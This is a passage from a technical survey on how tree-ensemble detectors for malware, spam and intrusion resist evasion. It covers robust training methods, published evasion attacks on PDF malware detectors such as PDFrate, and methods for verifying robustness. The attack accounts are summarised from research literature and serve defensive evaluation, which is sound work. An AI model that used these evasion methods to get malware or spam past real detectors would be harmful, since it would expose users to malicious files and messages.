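One reason is that robust splitting protects each threshold separately, but the attacker only needs to cross some combination of them. In the three-tree detector, the minimal L-infinity distance from the file at (0.62, 0.30) is 0.10, because the attacker has to raise x2 to Tree B's threshold of 0.40. Suppose robust training moves this threshold to 0.50, twice as far from the file. The attacker can now lower x1 to just under 0.5 and raise x2 to 0.35, without crossing Tree B's threshold. Tree A then gives −1, Tree B +1 and Tree C −1.5, so the score is −1.5 and the file passes. The minimal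 distance has increased only from 0.10 to 0.12.

Robust splitting also computes the derivatives G and H from the earlier trees' outputs on the unaltered examples. When it chooses a split in tree 50, it accounts for how an attacker could affect that split but treats the outputs of the first 49 trees as fixed. In a real attack, every tree receives the same altered input, so those outputs can change too.

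### Leaf values that anticipate the attacker

Another gap arises within a single tree because training picks one split at a time, while the attacker sees the finished tree and can choose the most damaging path through it. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) presents a training method that closes this gap for the training examples.

They describe the attacker by a set of rules and a budget instead of a distance. Each rule specifies which feature the attacker can change, for which starting values, by how much and at what cost. For a data set on credit-card defaults, for instance, the attacker can reduce a payment delay by one month, lower a bill by up to 4,000 Taiwan dollars or raise the amount of credit by up to 20,000. Each change costs 10, so a budget of 60 allows six changes. Unlike an ordinary distance, such rules can represent changes that go in only one direction.

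Treant minimizes the loss under attack, the total loss after the attacker has made the worst permitted change to each training example. For a candidate threshold, it sorts the examples into those that always go left, those that always go right and those whose side depends on the attacker. It then looks for the leaf values y_L and y_R that minimize

Σ_left ℓ(y_L, y) + Σ_right ℓ(y_R, y) + Σ_unknown max{ℓ(y_L, y), ℓ(y_R, y)},

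where ℓ is the loss on one example and y is its label. The maximum sends each uncertain example to whichever leaf gives the larger loss. There is no need to try every assignment, because the expression is convex for common losses, so a numerical solver can minimize it directly. Robust splitting, by contrast, evaluates its four assignments first and computes the leaf values for each of them separately.

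Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the method with seven examples whose labels are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. An ordinary tree with one test sends the first three left, to a leaf that predicts −1, and the rest right, to a leaf that predicts 2. Its total squared error is 2. But the attacker can push the example labeled 0 across the threshold, which raises the error to 5.

| Tree | Leaf values | Loss under attack |
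|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary**, one test | −1 and 2 | 5 |
| **Robust**, one test | −1.5 and 1.6 | 3.7 |
| **Robust**, careless second test | −1.5, 1 and 2 | 3.75 |
| **Robust**, constrained second test | −1.5, 1.5 and 2 | 3 |

The robust version assumes that the attacked example goes right and adjusts the leaves to −1.5 and 1.6. Next, the algorithm splits the right-hand leaf using a feature that the attacker can't change. The usual values would be 1 for the leaf with the attacked example and one example labeled 2, and 2 for the leaf with the other three examples.

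This change raises the total loss from 3.7 to 3.75, even though it looks like an improvement. The example with the label 0 now has a squared error of only 1 on the right and 2.25 on the left, so the attacker leaves it on the left.

Treant prevents this by enforcing attack invariance, which means that a new split must not make the attacker switch to a more damaging path. In the example, the attacked instance's loss on the right must stay at 2.25 or more, so the leaf value can't fall below 1.5. At 1.5, the attacker gains nothing by going left instead of right, and the loss under attack drops to 3. The algorithm passes such constraints down to every later split.

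Attack invariance keeps the training of each tree consistent with what the attacker can do to the training set. It doesn't guarantee anything for new inputs or for the combined decision of several trees. Calzavara and colleagues train each tree separately to resist attacks, then combine the trees in a random forest. They leave it to future work to account for the rest of the ensemble when training each tree.

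### Treant against the earlier defenses

Calzavara and colleagues compared Treant with adversarial boosting and robust splitting on three data sets, in ensembles of up to 100 trees. The attacker had full access to each trained ensemble. For every test input, an exhaustive search tried one change for each relevant interval between the ensemble's thresholds and kept the most damaging result. Each defended model was therefore tested on attacks built for it, not on inputs that had fooled another model.

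The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC) under attack. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive input above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each model was attacked with the same budget that its training had assumed.

| Data and budget | Adversarial boosting | Robust splitting | Treant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Census income**, 30 | 0.902 | 0.883 | 0.897 |
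| **Census income**, 120 | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| **Wine quality**, 20 | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.821 |
| **Wine quality**, 120 | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| **Credit default**, 10 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.765 |
| **Credit default**, 60 | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

The three methods performed similarly against attackers with small budgets, but Treant was clearly ahead at the largest budgets, where robust splitting was close to guessing on the census and wine data. Treant also did well against attackers much stronger than its training had assumed, which is useful because a defender rarely knows the attacker's budget. It performed slightly worse when there was no attack.

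The attacker in this test follows the kind of rules that Treant was designed for, while Chen and colleagues designed robust splitting for small changes in both directions. The results therefore don't show that Treant is better under L-infinity. Part of Treant's advantage over adversarial boosting may also come from the type of ensemble, since Treant's trees form a random forest and adversarial boosting produces boosted trees. In the same experiments, ordinary forests usually held up better than ordinary boosted trees.

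Adversarial boosting did better here than its results on digits suggested. Calzavara and colleagues trained it on examples from the same exhaustive attack they used in the test, and it matched or beat robust splitting in every row. Since the early trees were present in both experiments, this supports the idea that its weakness on digits came largely from a mismatch between the training and test attacks.

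### Minimizing a bound for the whole ensemble

Andriushchenko and Hein's method addresses a problem that robust splitting leaves open, that an attacker can change the output of every tree at once. The method bounds the ensemble's score by adding up the worst leaf value each tree can reach, and it also uses this bound for training. Zhang and colleagues describe the training as minimizing an upper bound on the robust error.

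In the three-tree detector, the file at (0.62, 0.30) has a score of 2.5. Its pessimistic score, the sum of the worst leaf values within an L-infinity budget of 0.08, is only 0.5. With the loss log(1 + exp(−2yF)) and a label of +1, the loss at the ordinary score is about 0.007, so training would gain little by raising this file's score further. At the pessimistic score the loss is about 0.31, so adding a tree that raises the score would still reduce it substantially.

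The calculation stays manageable because the bound treats the trees separately. When the algorithm adds a tree, the worst leaf values of the earlier trees are already fixed for each training example, so it needs only their sum and the worst leaf value that the new tree would allow.

If the pessimistic score for a malicious file is still positive, this method guarantees that no change to that file within the budget can evade the detector. A negative score doesn't prove that evasion is possible, because the bound can overstate how far the score can fall, as it did for some of the genetics data. Training that minimizes the bound may therefore give up accuracy to prevent attacks that aren't possible.

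### Removing examples near the other class

Adversarial pruning changes only the training data. Yang and colleagues remove examples until any two remaining examples with different labels are at least 2r apart, where r is the size of the perturbation the model should withstand. They then train a model on the rest with the usual algorithm.

The method treats the examples as points in a graph and connects each pair that has different labels and is too close together. To keep as much data as possible, it aims to delete the fewest points needed to remove every connection. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm solves this exactly in O(m√n) time, where n is the number of examples and m the number of connections. With three or more classes, the exact problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method deletes at most twice as many points as necessary.

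Suppose one malicious file lies close to three benign files. Deleting the malicious file removes all three connections, so the algorithm deletes it instead of the three benign files. This deletes fewer files, but it could be a problem for a security detector, because the malicious files that most resemble benign ones may be the most important training examples.

The theoretical argument for pruning starts from the classifier with the highest possible astuteness, which is the share of inputs that are classified correctly and have no evading input within r. In such a classifier, the regions where inputs of different classes are safe must be at least 2r apart. Pruning imposes the same separation on the training data, but a tree trained on separated data may not put its threshold in the middle of the gap. Images of different MNIST digits are already so far apart that pruning with r = 0.3 would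 remove few or none of them. The problem on such data is where training puts the thresholds, and pruning doesn't address that.

Yang and colleagues avoided this case by compressing the images to 25 features, which also brought the classes closer together. They used r = 0.3 throughout as a compromise between accuracy and robustness. The table shows how many times larger the average L-infinity distance became with pruning and with robust splitting. A value of 1 means no change.

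| Data | Tree, splitting | Tree, pruning | Forest, splitting | Forest, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Australian credit** | 5.86 | 2.37 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| **Cancer** | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.54 | 1.26 |
| **covtype** | 2.73 | 4.51 | 1.01 | 2.13 |
| **Diabetes** | 1.53 | 2.22 | 1.25 | 2.22 |
| **Fashion-MNIST**, 0 or 6 | 2.33 | 2.57 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| **Fashion-MNIST**, 3 or 5 | 3.03 | 2.06 | 1.23 | 1.41 |
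| **fourclass** | 1.23 | 3.04 | 1.92 | 3.59 |
| **halfmoon** | 1.98 | 2.58 | 1.01 | 1.82 |
| **MNIST**, 1 or 7 | 3.97 | 1.32 | 0.92 | 1.26 |

Pruning did better than robust splitting on six of the nine data sets for single trees and on seven for forests. The tree results come from the exact attack, so they reflect real changes in the minimal distance. On the diabetes data set, for example, the distance rose from 0.085 to about 0.19, which is still less than r.

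The forest results are less reliable because Yang and colleagues used only the approximate region-based attack, which can find changes far larger than the minimum. The attack gets its candidates from training examples of the other class, and pruning removes the examples closest to the boundary. If the attack searched only the pruned data, some of the apparent gain would come from a weaker attack.

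They also retrained each model once on evading examples within a distance of 0.3. This multiplied the average evasion distance for forests by between 0.87 and 1.19, so the retrained forests were about as easy to evade as before, even though the training examples came from an attack on the forest itself.

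## Do the attacks carry over to malware, spam and intrusion detectors?

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker changes feature values directly. A malware author has to change a file, and a spammer has to change messages, accounts or servers; the detector then computes its features from the result. Researchers call the set of these real objects the problem space. A point in feature space that evades the detector helps the attacker only if some working object has those features.

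### When the nearest cell is out of reach

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets out four constraints on such an object:

- The attacker can use only the transformations that are available to them.
- The object must still do what it did before, which automated tests can check.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive any automatic preprocessing that comes before the model.

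Features also depend on one another. Suppose that in the three-tree detector, x2 is the file's size on a scale from 0 to 1, and x1 is the share of the file that is script. The malware needs all of its script, so the attacker can only add other content. The amount of script, x1 × x2 = 0.62 × 0.30 = 0.186, stays the same as the file grows.

The nearest evading cell under L-infinity has x1 from 0.5 to below 0.55 and x2 at 0.4 or more. The product of x1 and x2 is at least 0.20 everywhere in that cell, which is too high for any version of this file. As the file grows, x1 falls and x2 rises. The file first evades the detector, with a score of −1.5, when x1 drops below 0.5 and x2 passes 0.372.

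If x1 is instead a count that the attacker can only increase, evasion is impossible, because x1 stays at 0.62 or above, where the score is never lower than 0.3.

| Rule | Closest evading input | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|
| **No constraints** | (0.54, 0.40) | 0.10 |
| **Fixed amount of script** | x1 just under 0.5, x2 just over 0.372 | just over 0.12 |
| **x1 can only increase** | none | – |

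An attacker who has to build a real file can use only some of the perturbations possible in feature space, so the exact minimum perturbation there is still a lower bound for that attacker. The bound may be far too low, though, because feature-space attacks can use impossible values. Rajhans and Khawarev's phishing attacks, for instance, could set a yes/no feature to 0.15.

Assuming too many constraints on an attacker can make a detector look more robust than it is. The intrusion detectors in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* withstood an exact attack, but only for the changes that the study allowed. The result doesn't cover other changes that a real attacker might be able to make.

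### An attack on a deployed PDF detector

Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, used real files to test attacks on PDFrate, an online service that estimated whether a PDF file was malicious. PDFrate used a random forest of 1,000 trees and returned the share that voted "malicious".

PDFrate used 202 features, such as the file's size and the number of fonts, and its designers had publicly described 135 of them. Šrndić and Laskov could set 35 features to any value and could increase but not decrease another 33, so they could change about a third of the features. They couldn't see the deployed trees. They tested four scenarios, in which the attacker knew the published features and also had the training data, the learning algorithm, both or neither.

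Šrndić and Laskov used two attacks. The mimicry attack changes a malicious file's feature values to match those of a benign file as closely as possible. It tries 30 benign files and keeps the version that best evades a classifier on the attacker's own computer. The other attack runs gradient descent on a surrogate, an SVM that they trained. They added a second term that pulls the input toward regions where benign files are common, because the gradient alone can lead to feature values that no real file has.

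Even so, the gradient attack sometimes produced feature values that no real file could have. For one file, it produced a size of −426,760 bytes and an author name that had a length of 0 but contained 11 characters. Šrndić and Laskov built a valid file with features as close as possible to the attack's values and hoped that this would be enough, rather than trying to work out all the dependencies between features in advance.

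The attacks started from 100 malicious files, 97 of which PDFrate had scored at 100%. When the attacker knew only the features, following the surrogate's gradient reduced the median score to about 33%, and mimicry reduced it to about 42%. Adding the training data lowered the gradient attack's median to 29%. Mimicry reached its lowest median, 28%, when the attacker knew both the training data and the algorithm. With a cutoff of 50%, at least three-quarters of the files would have passed in every attack except mimicry with the features alone. A separate analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

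The gradient therefore helped most in the scenario where the attacker knew least. This is surprising because the surrogate in that scenario was poor. It classified 99.5% of the attacker's own data correctly but only 61% of PDFrate's training data, and it misclassified more than a quarter of the malicious starting files as benign before any attack. The attacker still gained more from following its gradient than from copying benign files. When the attacker had the right data and algorithm, it could train a close copy of PDFrate, but picking the best of 30 imitations of benign files then worked as well as following a gradient.

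Transfer was far from complete. The gradient attack moved all 100 files deep into the region the SVM classified as benign, but around 30% of PDFrate's trees still voted "malicious" for a typical file. PDFrate's designers hadn't specified a cutoff, so a defender could have chosen a lower one and caught more of the altered files, but with more false alarms. At false-alarm rates below 0.5%, the attacks reduced detection sharply.

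PDFrate was also a convenient target because it was a research system with published features, it returned exact scores, and the model under attack was never retrained. Šrndić and Laskov chose it partly for these reasons, and they note that better-known malware detectors have features that are secret or much harder to control.

### A feature-space attack that failed on real files

PDFrate's designers had already tested an attack that set the most important features of malicious examples to random values typical of benign files, and accuracy fell sharply. But they changed the feature vectors directly rather than the files.

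Šrndić and Laskov repeated the test in feature space and on real files, with up to ten features. In feature space, they got much the same result as the designers. On real files, the attack had almost no effect. They could modify only five of the ten features, and every change disturbed others. A tester who worked only in feature space would have worried about this ineffective attack and might have missed mimicry, which works on real files.

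The designers' defense similarly failed against an attack it had not been trained on. They altered some of the malicious training examples in the way they expected an attacker to, and the retrained forest resisted that attack, but its accuracy against mimicry was below 10%. Retraining with mimicry examples restored the resistance to mimicry. Adversarial boosting had the same problem with handwritten digits.

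### Genetic search on whole files

An attacker can avoid having to translate features back into a file by searching over files directly. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, make random changes to a malicious file and look for a variant that stays malicious but that the detector classifies as benign. They use genetic programming, which creates new candidates from the best ones so far.

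The search in *Automatically Evading Classifiers* runs in rounds. In each round, a fitness function scores every variant by combining the target classifier's output with the result from an oracle, a separate test of whether the variant is still malicious. The score rises as the variant gets closer to success. The search then drops the hopeless variants, and it stops when one evades the classifier or when it reaches a limit on rounds.

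Dependencies between features cause no difficulty here, because the detector computes the features of each variant itself. The attacker doesn't need to know what the features are, but must test every variant with the oracle as well as query the detector.

Xu and colleagues ran the search on PDFrate and on Hidost, an SVM whose features are the structural paths in a PDF. It found evading variants of all 500 malicious files for both classifiers. The PDFrate target was an open-source reimplementation, not the live service. The result is also little evidence of a weakness specific to trees, since the SVM did no better. Xu and colleagues attribute the evasion to superficial features, which can change without affecting what the file does.

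*Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang, 2017) describes a later attack that needs less information. The attack scores each variant by its progress toward evasion, even though the detector provides only limited feedback. Cheng and colleagues solve a similar problem in feature space by turning labels into distances. Dang's attack evaded both PDFrate and Hidost every time and outperformed earlier attacks that had access to the classifiers' scores.

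These success rates don't measure how small the changes were. Xu and colleagues required the modified file to still work but not to resemble the original, so their 100% success rate isn't comparable with one measured under a distance limit.

### Putting the attacker's costs into the split search

A detector should rely on features that are hard for an attacker to change. Robust splitting can't account for this difference between features, because an L-infinity budget allows every feature to move equally far in both directions. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single budget with a separate interval for each feature.

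They ask a domain expert to judge how costly it is to raise or lower each feature. The cost may be money, since a new domain name is cheaper than a new server. A change may also stop the attack from working or make it more conspicuous. The expert puts each direction into one of four categories (negligible, low, medium or high), and each category has a maximum change. In the simplest version, an attacker can move feature j from x_j to anywhere in

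[x_j − l_j, x_j + h_j],

where l_j and h_j are the limits for lowering and raising it. The interval can also depend on the feature's current value or on whether the example is malicious.

The training algorithm uses these intervals whenever it considers a split. For a threshold η on feature j, it does the following:

1. It finds the examples that could cross the threshold, which are those between η − h_j and η + l_j.
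2. It leaves all other examples on their own side.
3. It takes the uncertain examples one at a time and puts each on whichever side makes the split worse.
4. It scores the split with this assignment, then picks the feature and threshold with the best score.

Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and the attacker can raise the feature by up to 0.12 but lower it by only 0.02. The uncertain examples, which the attacker could move across the threshold, are those between 0.38 and 0.52. A malicious file at 0.55 can't be moved across, but robust splitting with an ε of 0.12 would treat it as uncertain because it assumes the attacker can also lower the feature by 0.12.

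This can reverse the choice of split. In the earlier example with eight files, robust splitting rejected a perfect split on x1 because four of the files could cross the threshold. If x1 is so hard to change that none of the files can cross it, the split's worst-case score rises from 0 to 4. The cost-aware algorithm then keeps the perfect split, since the alternative on x2 scores only 2.4.

Treant also lets a defender specify what an attacker can do, but it must compute which combinations of rules and costs fit the budget. Here the training algorithm can identify the uncertain examples directly from the intervals.

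### The new algorithm without costs

Step 3 is useful even if every feature has the same limits. Robust splitting for boosted trees checks only four ways the uncertain examples could move, while the new algorithm decides for each example separately. This greedy rule may still miss the worst case, but on four data sets it found a more damaging assignment than the older heuristics in 88% to 99.7% of splits.

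Chen, Wang and colleagues used the exact attack to measure the minimal L-infinity distance needed to evade their models. For boosted trees, this distance was on average 2.78 times that of ordinary models and 1.25 times that of models with robust splitting. For random forests, the factors were 3.52 and 1.7.

Part of the gain for boosted trees may come from a better choice of ε. On two of the four data sets, the new method used a much smaller ε than robust splitting did, such as 0.035 instead of 0.2 for cod-rna, the genetics data. A separate test with random forests showed that 0.2 was too large for cod-rna. The best forest that robust splitting produced had a validation accuracy of 79.5% with an ε of 0.2 and 91% with 0.03.

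On ijcnn1, the forest's average distance rose from 0.028 to 0.111, the second-largest improvement among the forests, but this kind of robustness is undesirable. The forest's accuracy was only 92.3% on a test set where 90.5% of the examples are negative. It rarely predicted the positive class, which probably explains why it was so hard to push negative examples across the boundary.

### The spam experiment

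Chen, Wang and colleagues used about 187,000 malicious and 236,000 benign tweets with links for the test with costs. The detector has 25 features, many of which describe the redirection chain, the series of servers a user passes through between the tweet and the final page. The table shows how the researchers rated some of the features.

| Feature | Cost to lower | Cost to raise |
|---|---|---|
| **Distance** in km that the chain covers | high | negligible |
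| **Countries** in the chain | medium | negligible |
| **Domains** in the chain | low | negligible |
| **IP addresses** per final page | low | high |
| **Tweets** from the account | negligible | medium |

Spammers often use compromised machines around the world, so their redirect chains tend to cover long distances. To look benign, a spammer would have to shorten the route by paying for servers close to one another. A simple filter can catch an account that suddenly posts far more tweets than others.

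They trained 19 cost-aware models with different limits and tested them by adapting the exact attack to minimize the attacker's total cost. In the main version, moving a feature by its full range costs 1 for a change in the negligible category, 2 for low and 4 for medium. Changes in the high category are impossible. The table compares three of the cost-aware models with ordinary training and robust splitting.

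| Model | Limits (negligible, low, medium, high) | Average cost to evade | Accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | – | 0.010 | 99.38% | 0.89% |
| **Robust splitting** | 0.03 for all | 0.080 | 96.59% | 5.49% |
| **Robust splitting** | 0.05 for all | 0.133 | 94.51% | 7.27% |
| **Robust splitting** | 0.1 for all | 0.156 | 91.89% | 11.96% |
| **Cost-aware M1** | 0.08, 0.04, 0.02, 0 | 0.099 | 98.24% | 2.05% |
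| **Cost-aware M2** | 0.12, 0.06, 0.03, 0 | 0.106 | 96.54% | 4.09% |
| **Cost-aware M6** | 0.09, 0.06, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.104 | 97.82% | 2.65% |

M2 increases the cost of evasion by a factor of 10.6, from 0.010 to 0.106. Robust splitting with a limit of 0.1 increases it more, by a factor of 15.6, but flags almost one benign tweet in eight. The main advantage of the cost-aware models is that they lose less accuracy for a similar gain. For example, M6 is harder to evade than robust splitting with a limit of 0.03 and has fewer than half as many false positives.

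M2 isn't an attractive choice, because M6 costs the attacker almost as much and M1 only slightly less, while both make far fewer mistakes. On the 71,070 benign tweets in the test set, the ordinary model raises about 630 false alarms, M1 about 1,460, M6 about 1,880 and M2 about 2,910. Even M1 would be hard to justify for a service that handles millions of tweets a day.

The factor of 10.6 also depends on the baseline. The ordinary model had 30 trees with a maximum depth of 8, whereas the others had 150 trees with a maximum depth of 24. Without an ordinary model of the larger size, we can't tell how much of the increase comes from the training method. The comparison between robust splitting and cost-aware training doesn't have this problem.

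The costs are relative weights, not sums of money. A cost of 0.106 means an attacker who uses only negligible-cost changes has to move features by a total of about 11% of one feature's range. That may still be easy. In the test, the attacker also assigns features the same relative costs that the defender used to train M2. But M2 did well even when Chen, Wang and colleagues changed the attacker's weights, with an increase of 7 to 9 times under the three other cost models.

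Training with wider limits didn't reliably make evasion harder. Raising M2's limits step by step in the same proportions reduced the cost of evasion from 0.106 to 0.034 and lowered accuracy to 93.85%. A defender therefore has to try several settings and attack each resulting model.

The test attack changes each feature independently, but the number of countries in a chain and the distance it covers depend on each other, so some of the evading inputs may not match any possible chain. If a spammer's costs follow these weights, the measured figures are lower bounds.

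### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, several of whom work in the security industry, argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that most of this research concerns attackers who are rare in practice. Their evidence comes from deployed systems.

Apruzzese and colleagues first looked for examples of evasion in the records of a commercial phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated 40 of the most targeted websites. The researchers went through 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to evade the detector. The tactics were simple, and phishers have used similar ones for decades. Company names in an unusual style appeared on 25 pages, blurred logos on 23 and cropped images on 20.

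The detector was an ensemble of image classifiers, so the study doesn't show how attackers try to evade tree models. Its pages also came from cases the detector was uncertain about, so it may have missed the most successful attacks, which the detector would have confidently labeled benign. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how any given page was made. When they presented the paper in 2023, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

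Their second case is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. Each detector returned a probability, and the ranking also depended on the number of queries. Four teams evaded every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners had planned to copy the models but decided this would take too many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead.

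The winning attack used the fewest queries, but it took two people 42 days. A one-person team that used 608 queries finished in 12 days. The query counts that researchers usually report therefore leave out people's time, which may be the main resource an attack requires.

The third case is Facebook's defense against spam, which makes it difficult to send queries at all. One layer blocks automated activity, a second checks for fake or stolen accounts, and a third checks for unusual behavior. A model judges the content only after it passes these layers. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and the same input may get different responses. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice the models are part of larger systems.

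*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion. It says that an outsider can't see an intrusion detector's gradients or query it, and that the features are too closely related to change freely. It considers changes made without any knowledge of the model to be the most practical kind of attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier reviews of the question ignored how models change over time, even though an attack that works today may fail after the next retraining.

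These are good reasons to doubt that many criminals run gradient descent on a smoothed forest, but weaker reasons to think that a detector is safe. Šrndić and Laskov had no access to PDFrate's trees, its features were strongly interdependent, and they sent it only their finished files. Most of these files would still have passed at a cutoff of 50%. Xu and colleagues used no gradient and succeeded every time. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best ones. In its experiments with a gradient-guided attack, testing more candidates at each step helped only up to a point, because the gradient had already identified the important positions.

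Defenders also can't assume that their model will stay secret or that attackers will stay unsophisticated. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out more capable attackers in future. An exact attack with full access gives a limit that holds for all attackers, including those who guess, although it doesn't predict what they will do.

That limit applies only to small changes, though, and the phishers in the study weren't trying to keep their changes small. Some removed the company's logo from the page, which may change many features by a large amount at once. Such changes might still fool a robust model, because robust training covers only inputs close to the training examples.

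## How can a deployed tree ensemble be tested and monitored?

The company that runs a detector has its trees, so it can test the detector with any white-box attack. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimal evasion distance. On the three-tree detector, the greedy attack succeeds with a change of just over 0.12, while the actual minimum is 0.10. Verification gives a lower bound by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the decision.

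If a verifier proves that no change of up to 0.09 works, the smallest change that works lies between 0.09 and just over 0.12. If that gap is wide, the attack may have missed closer evading inputs, the verifier's lower bound may be too loose, or both. The tester has to improve the attack or the verifier to find out.

The same reasoning applies to a whole test set with a fixed distance budget. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 inputs correctly, an attack within the budget succeeds on 300 of them, and a verifier proves another 600 safe. The remaining 100 are undecided, so between 60% and 70% of the inputs withstand every attack within the budget. A tester who ran only the attack would report 70%, the upper bound.

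### Leaves that fit together

Chen and colleagues verify an ensemble by turning it into a graph. To check whether any change within an L-infinity budget can flip a decision, their method does the following:

1. It computes the box that each leaf covers and drops the leaves that the input can't reach within the budget.
2. It draws a point for each remaining leaf and connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap.
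3. It looks for cliques, which are sets of points that are all connected to one another, with one leaf from every tree.
4. It adds up the leaf values in each clique. If no total gives the other class, the decision is safe.

Each of these cliques is a valid leaf tuple. Checking pairs is enough because the leaves cover boxes, and if every two boxes in a set overlap, they all share a region. Other shapes, such as discs, can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point.

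For the file at (0.62, 0.30) and a budget of 0.10, there are five cliques. One consists of Tree A's +1 leaf (x1 at least 0.5), Tree B's −1.2 leaf (x2 at least 0.4) and Tree C's −1.5 leaf (x1 below 0.55 and x2 at least 0.35). These leaves overlap where x1 is at least 0.5 but below 0.55 and x2 is at least 0.4. Their values add up to −1.7, so the file can evade the detector. The other four cliques have positive totals.

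A budget of 0.09 is too small to reach Tree B's −1.2 leaf. The three remaining cliques have totals of 2.5, 2.5 and 0.5, which proves that no change of this size can change the classification. Chen and colleagues repeat the check with ten budgets, halving the range of possible distances each time.

Listing every clique takes polynomial time if the number of features is fixed, but this helps only when there are very few features. For K trees with n leaves each and d features, the bound is proportional to (2Kn)^d. With 100 trees, 64 leaves per tree and ten features, that is about 10⁴¹.

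### Merging a few trees at a time

For larger models, Chen and colleagues settle for a lower bound. The simplest version adds up the worst reachable leaf value from each tree, as Andriushchenko and Hein's bound does. This can be too pessimistic if no single input can reach all of those leaves.

Suppose the detector had a fourth tree, D, that gives −1 if x1 is at least 0.6 and +1 otherwise. The file's score would be 1.5. With a budget of 0.09, the worst leaves would add up to 1 + 1 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the simple bound can't prove that the file's classification will hold. But no file can reach the worst leaves of both Tree C and Tree D, because C gives −1.5 only if x1 is below 0.55 and D gives −1 only if x1 is at least 0.6.

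The method therefore merges trees in small groups and keeps only the combinations of leaves that overlap. Merging C and D changes their lowest joint output from −2.5 to −0.5, which raises the total to 1.5, and the proof succeeds. The overlap of two boxes is also a box, so the method can then merge the groups. The answer is exact after the last merge, but the work grows so quickly that the tester usually has to stop earlier.

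The table compares the resulting lower bounds with exact distances and with the distances found by Cheng and colleagues' label-only attack. All the models are boosted trees with ordinary training, and the distances are averages in the L-infinity norm.

| Data | Verification | Exact minimum | Label-only attack | Time, verification | Time, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Breast cancer** | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.001 s | 0.012 s |
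| **Diabetes** | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.018 s | 0.061 s |
| **covtype** | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.058 | 3.4 s | 355 s |
| **HIGGS** | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.015 | 1.3 s | 68 min |
| **webspam** | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 | 0.4 s | 47 s |
| **MNIST** | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.070 | 5.1 s | 367 s |

On webspam, the upper bound is 54 times the lower bound. Nearly all of this gap comes from the attack, whose result is about 36 times the true minimum, while the verifier's bound is about two-thirds of the minimum. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on the same data, the leaf-tuple attack averaged 0.001, and using that as the upper bound would narrow the gap to a factor of about two. Testers who see a wide gap on a tree model should probably try a stronger attack first.

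The exact method's averages for covtype, HIGGS and MNIST cover only 50 inputs, compared with 500 for the verifier, so small differences there mean little. The verifier is clearly faster, though. On a robustly trained MNIST model with 200 trees, Chen and colleagues used it to prove that 78% of the test images were correctly classified and safe against changes of up to 0.2. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for the exact method.

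When the verifier stops early, a failed proof does not show that an attack exists. Chandra and colleagues used the verifier to search around 2,200 test inputs for the ijcnn1 model and reported 258 cases in which a small change altered the decision. If they stopped the verifier before the last merge, some of those cases may not be real attacks.

The method also works for any box of permitted changes, so a tester can include some of the limits that real attackers face. For example, if the malware author can only increase x1, the box covers x1 from 0.62 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 1, and the method proves that the file can't evade the three-tree detector. A box can't represent a link between features, such as when a file grows but the amount of script in it stays fixed.

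### Searching the promising combinations first

Merging C with D helped in the example, but merging A with C and B with D would have left the bound at −0.5. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, criticize the clique method because it doesn't guide the choice of merges. Their verifier, Veritas, extends one combination at a time, always choosing the one that looks worst for the model.

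For a flagged file, Veritas picks a leaf from the first tree, then a compatible leaf from the second, and so on. It rates each partial combination by adding the values of the chosen leaves to the lowest compatible value in each remaining tree, so no completion can score lower than the rating. If the lowest rating is positive, the file can't evade the model within the budget.

On the three-tree detector with a budget of 0.10, the +1 leaf is the only one within reach in Tree A. Adding Tree B's +1 leaf gives a rating of 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, while adding its −1.2 leaf gives 1 − 1.2 − 1.5 = −1.7. Veritas continues with the −1.2 leaf and finds an evading input by adding Tree C's −1.5 leaf, without having to complete the other branch.

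This search can also take too long in large models, so Veritas can give less weight to the estimates for the remaining trees. It then completes combinations sooner, although they may not be the worst ones. Any complete combination that flips the decision is an attack, so a tester who stops early can have both a bound and an input that evades the model.

Devos and colleagues compared the two verifiers on a boosted MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5. Veritas reached the clique method's best bound on the score faster in 98% of the calculations, and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%. It proved a larger safe distance in only 15.5% of the searches, and the same distance as the clique method in the rest. In 99% of the searches, Veritas could also show that its distance was the true minimum. Larger models were harder to verify. In tests with 25 to 500 trees and much wider ranges of permitted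 inputs, the gap between the bounds grew with both the number of trees and their depth.

### Training trees that are easy to verify

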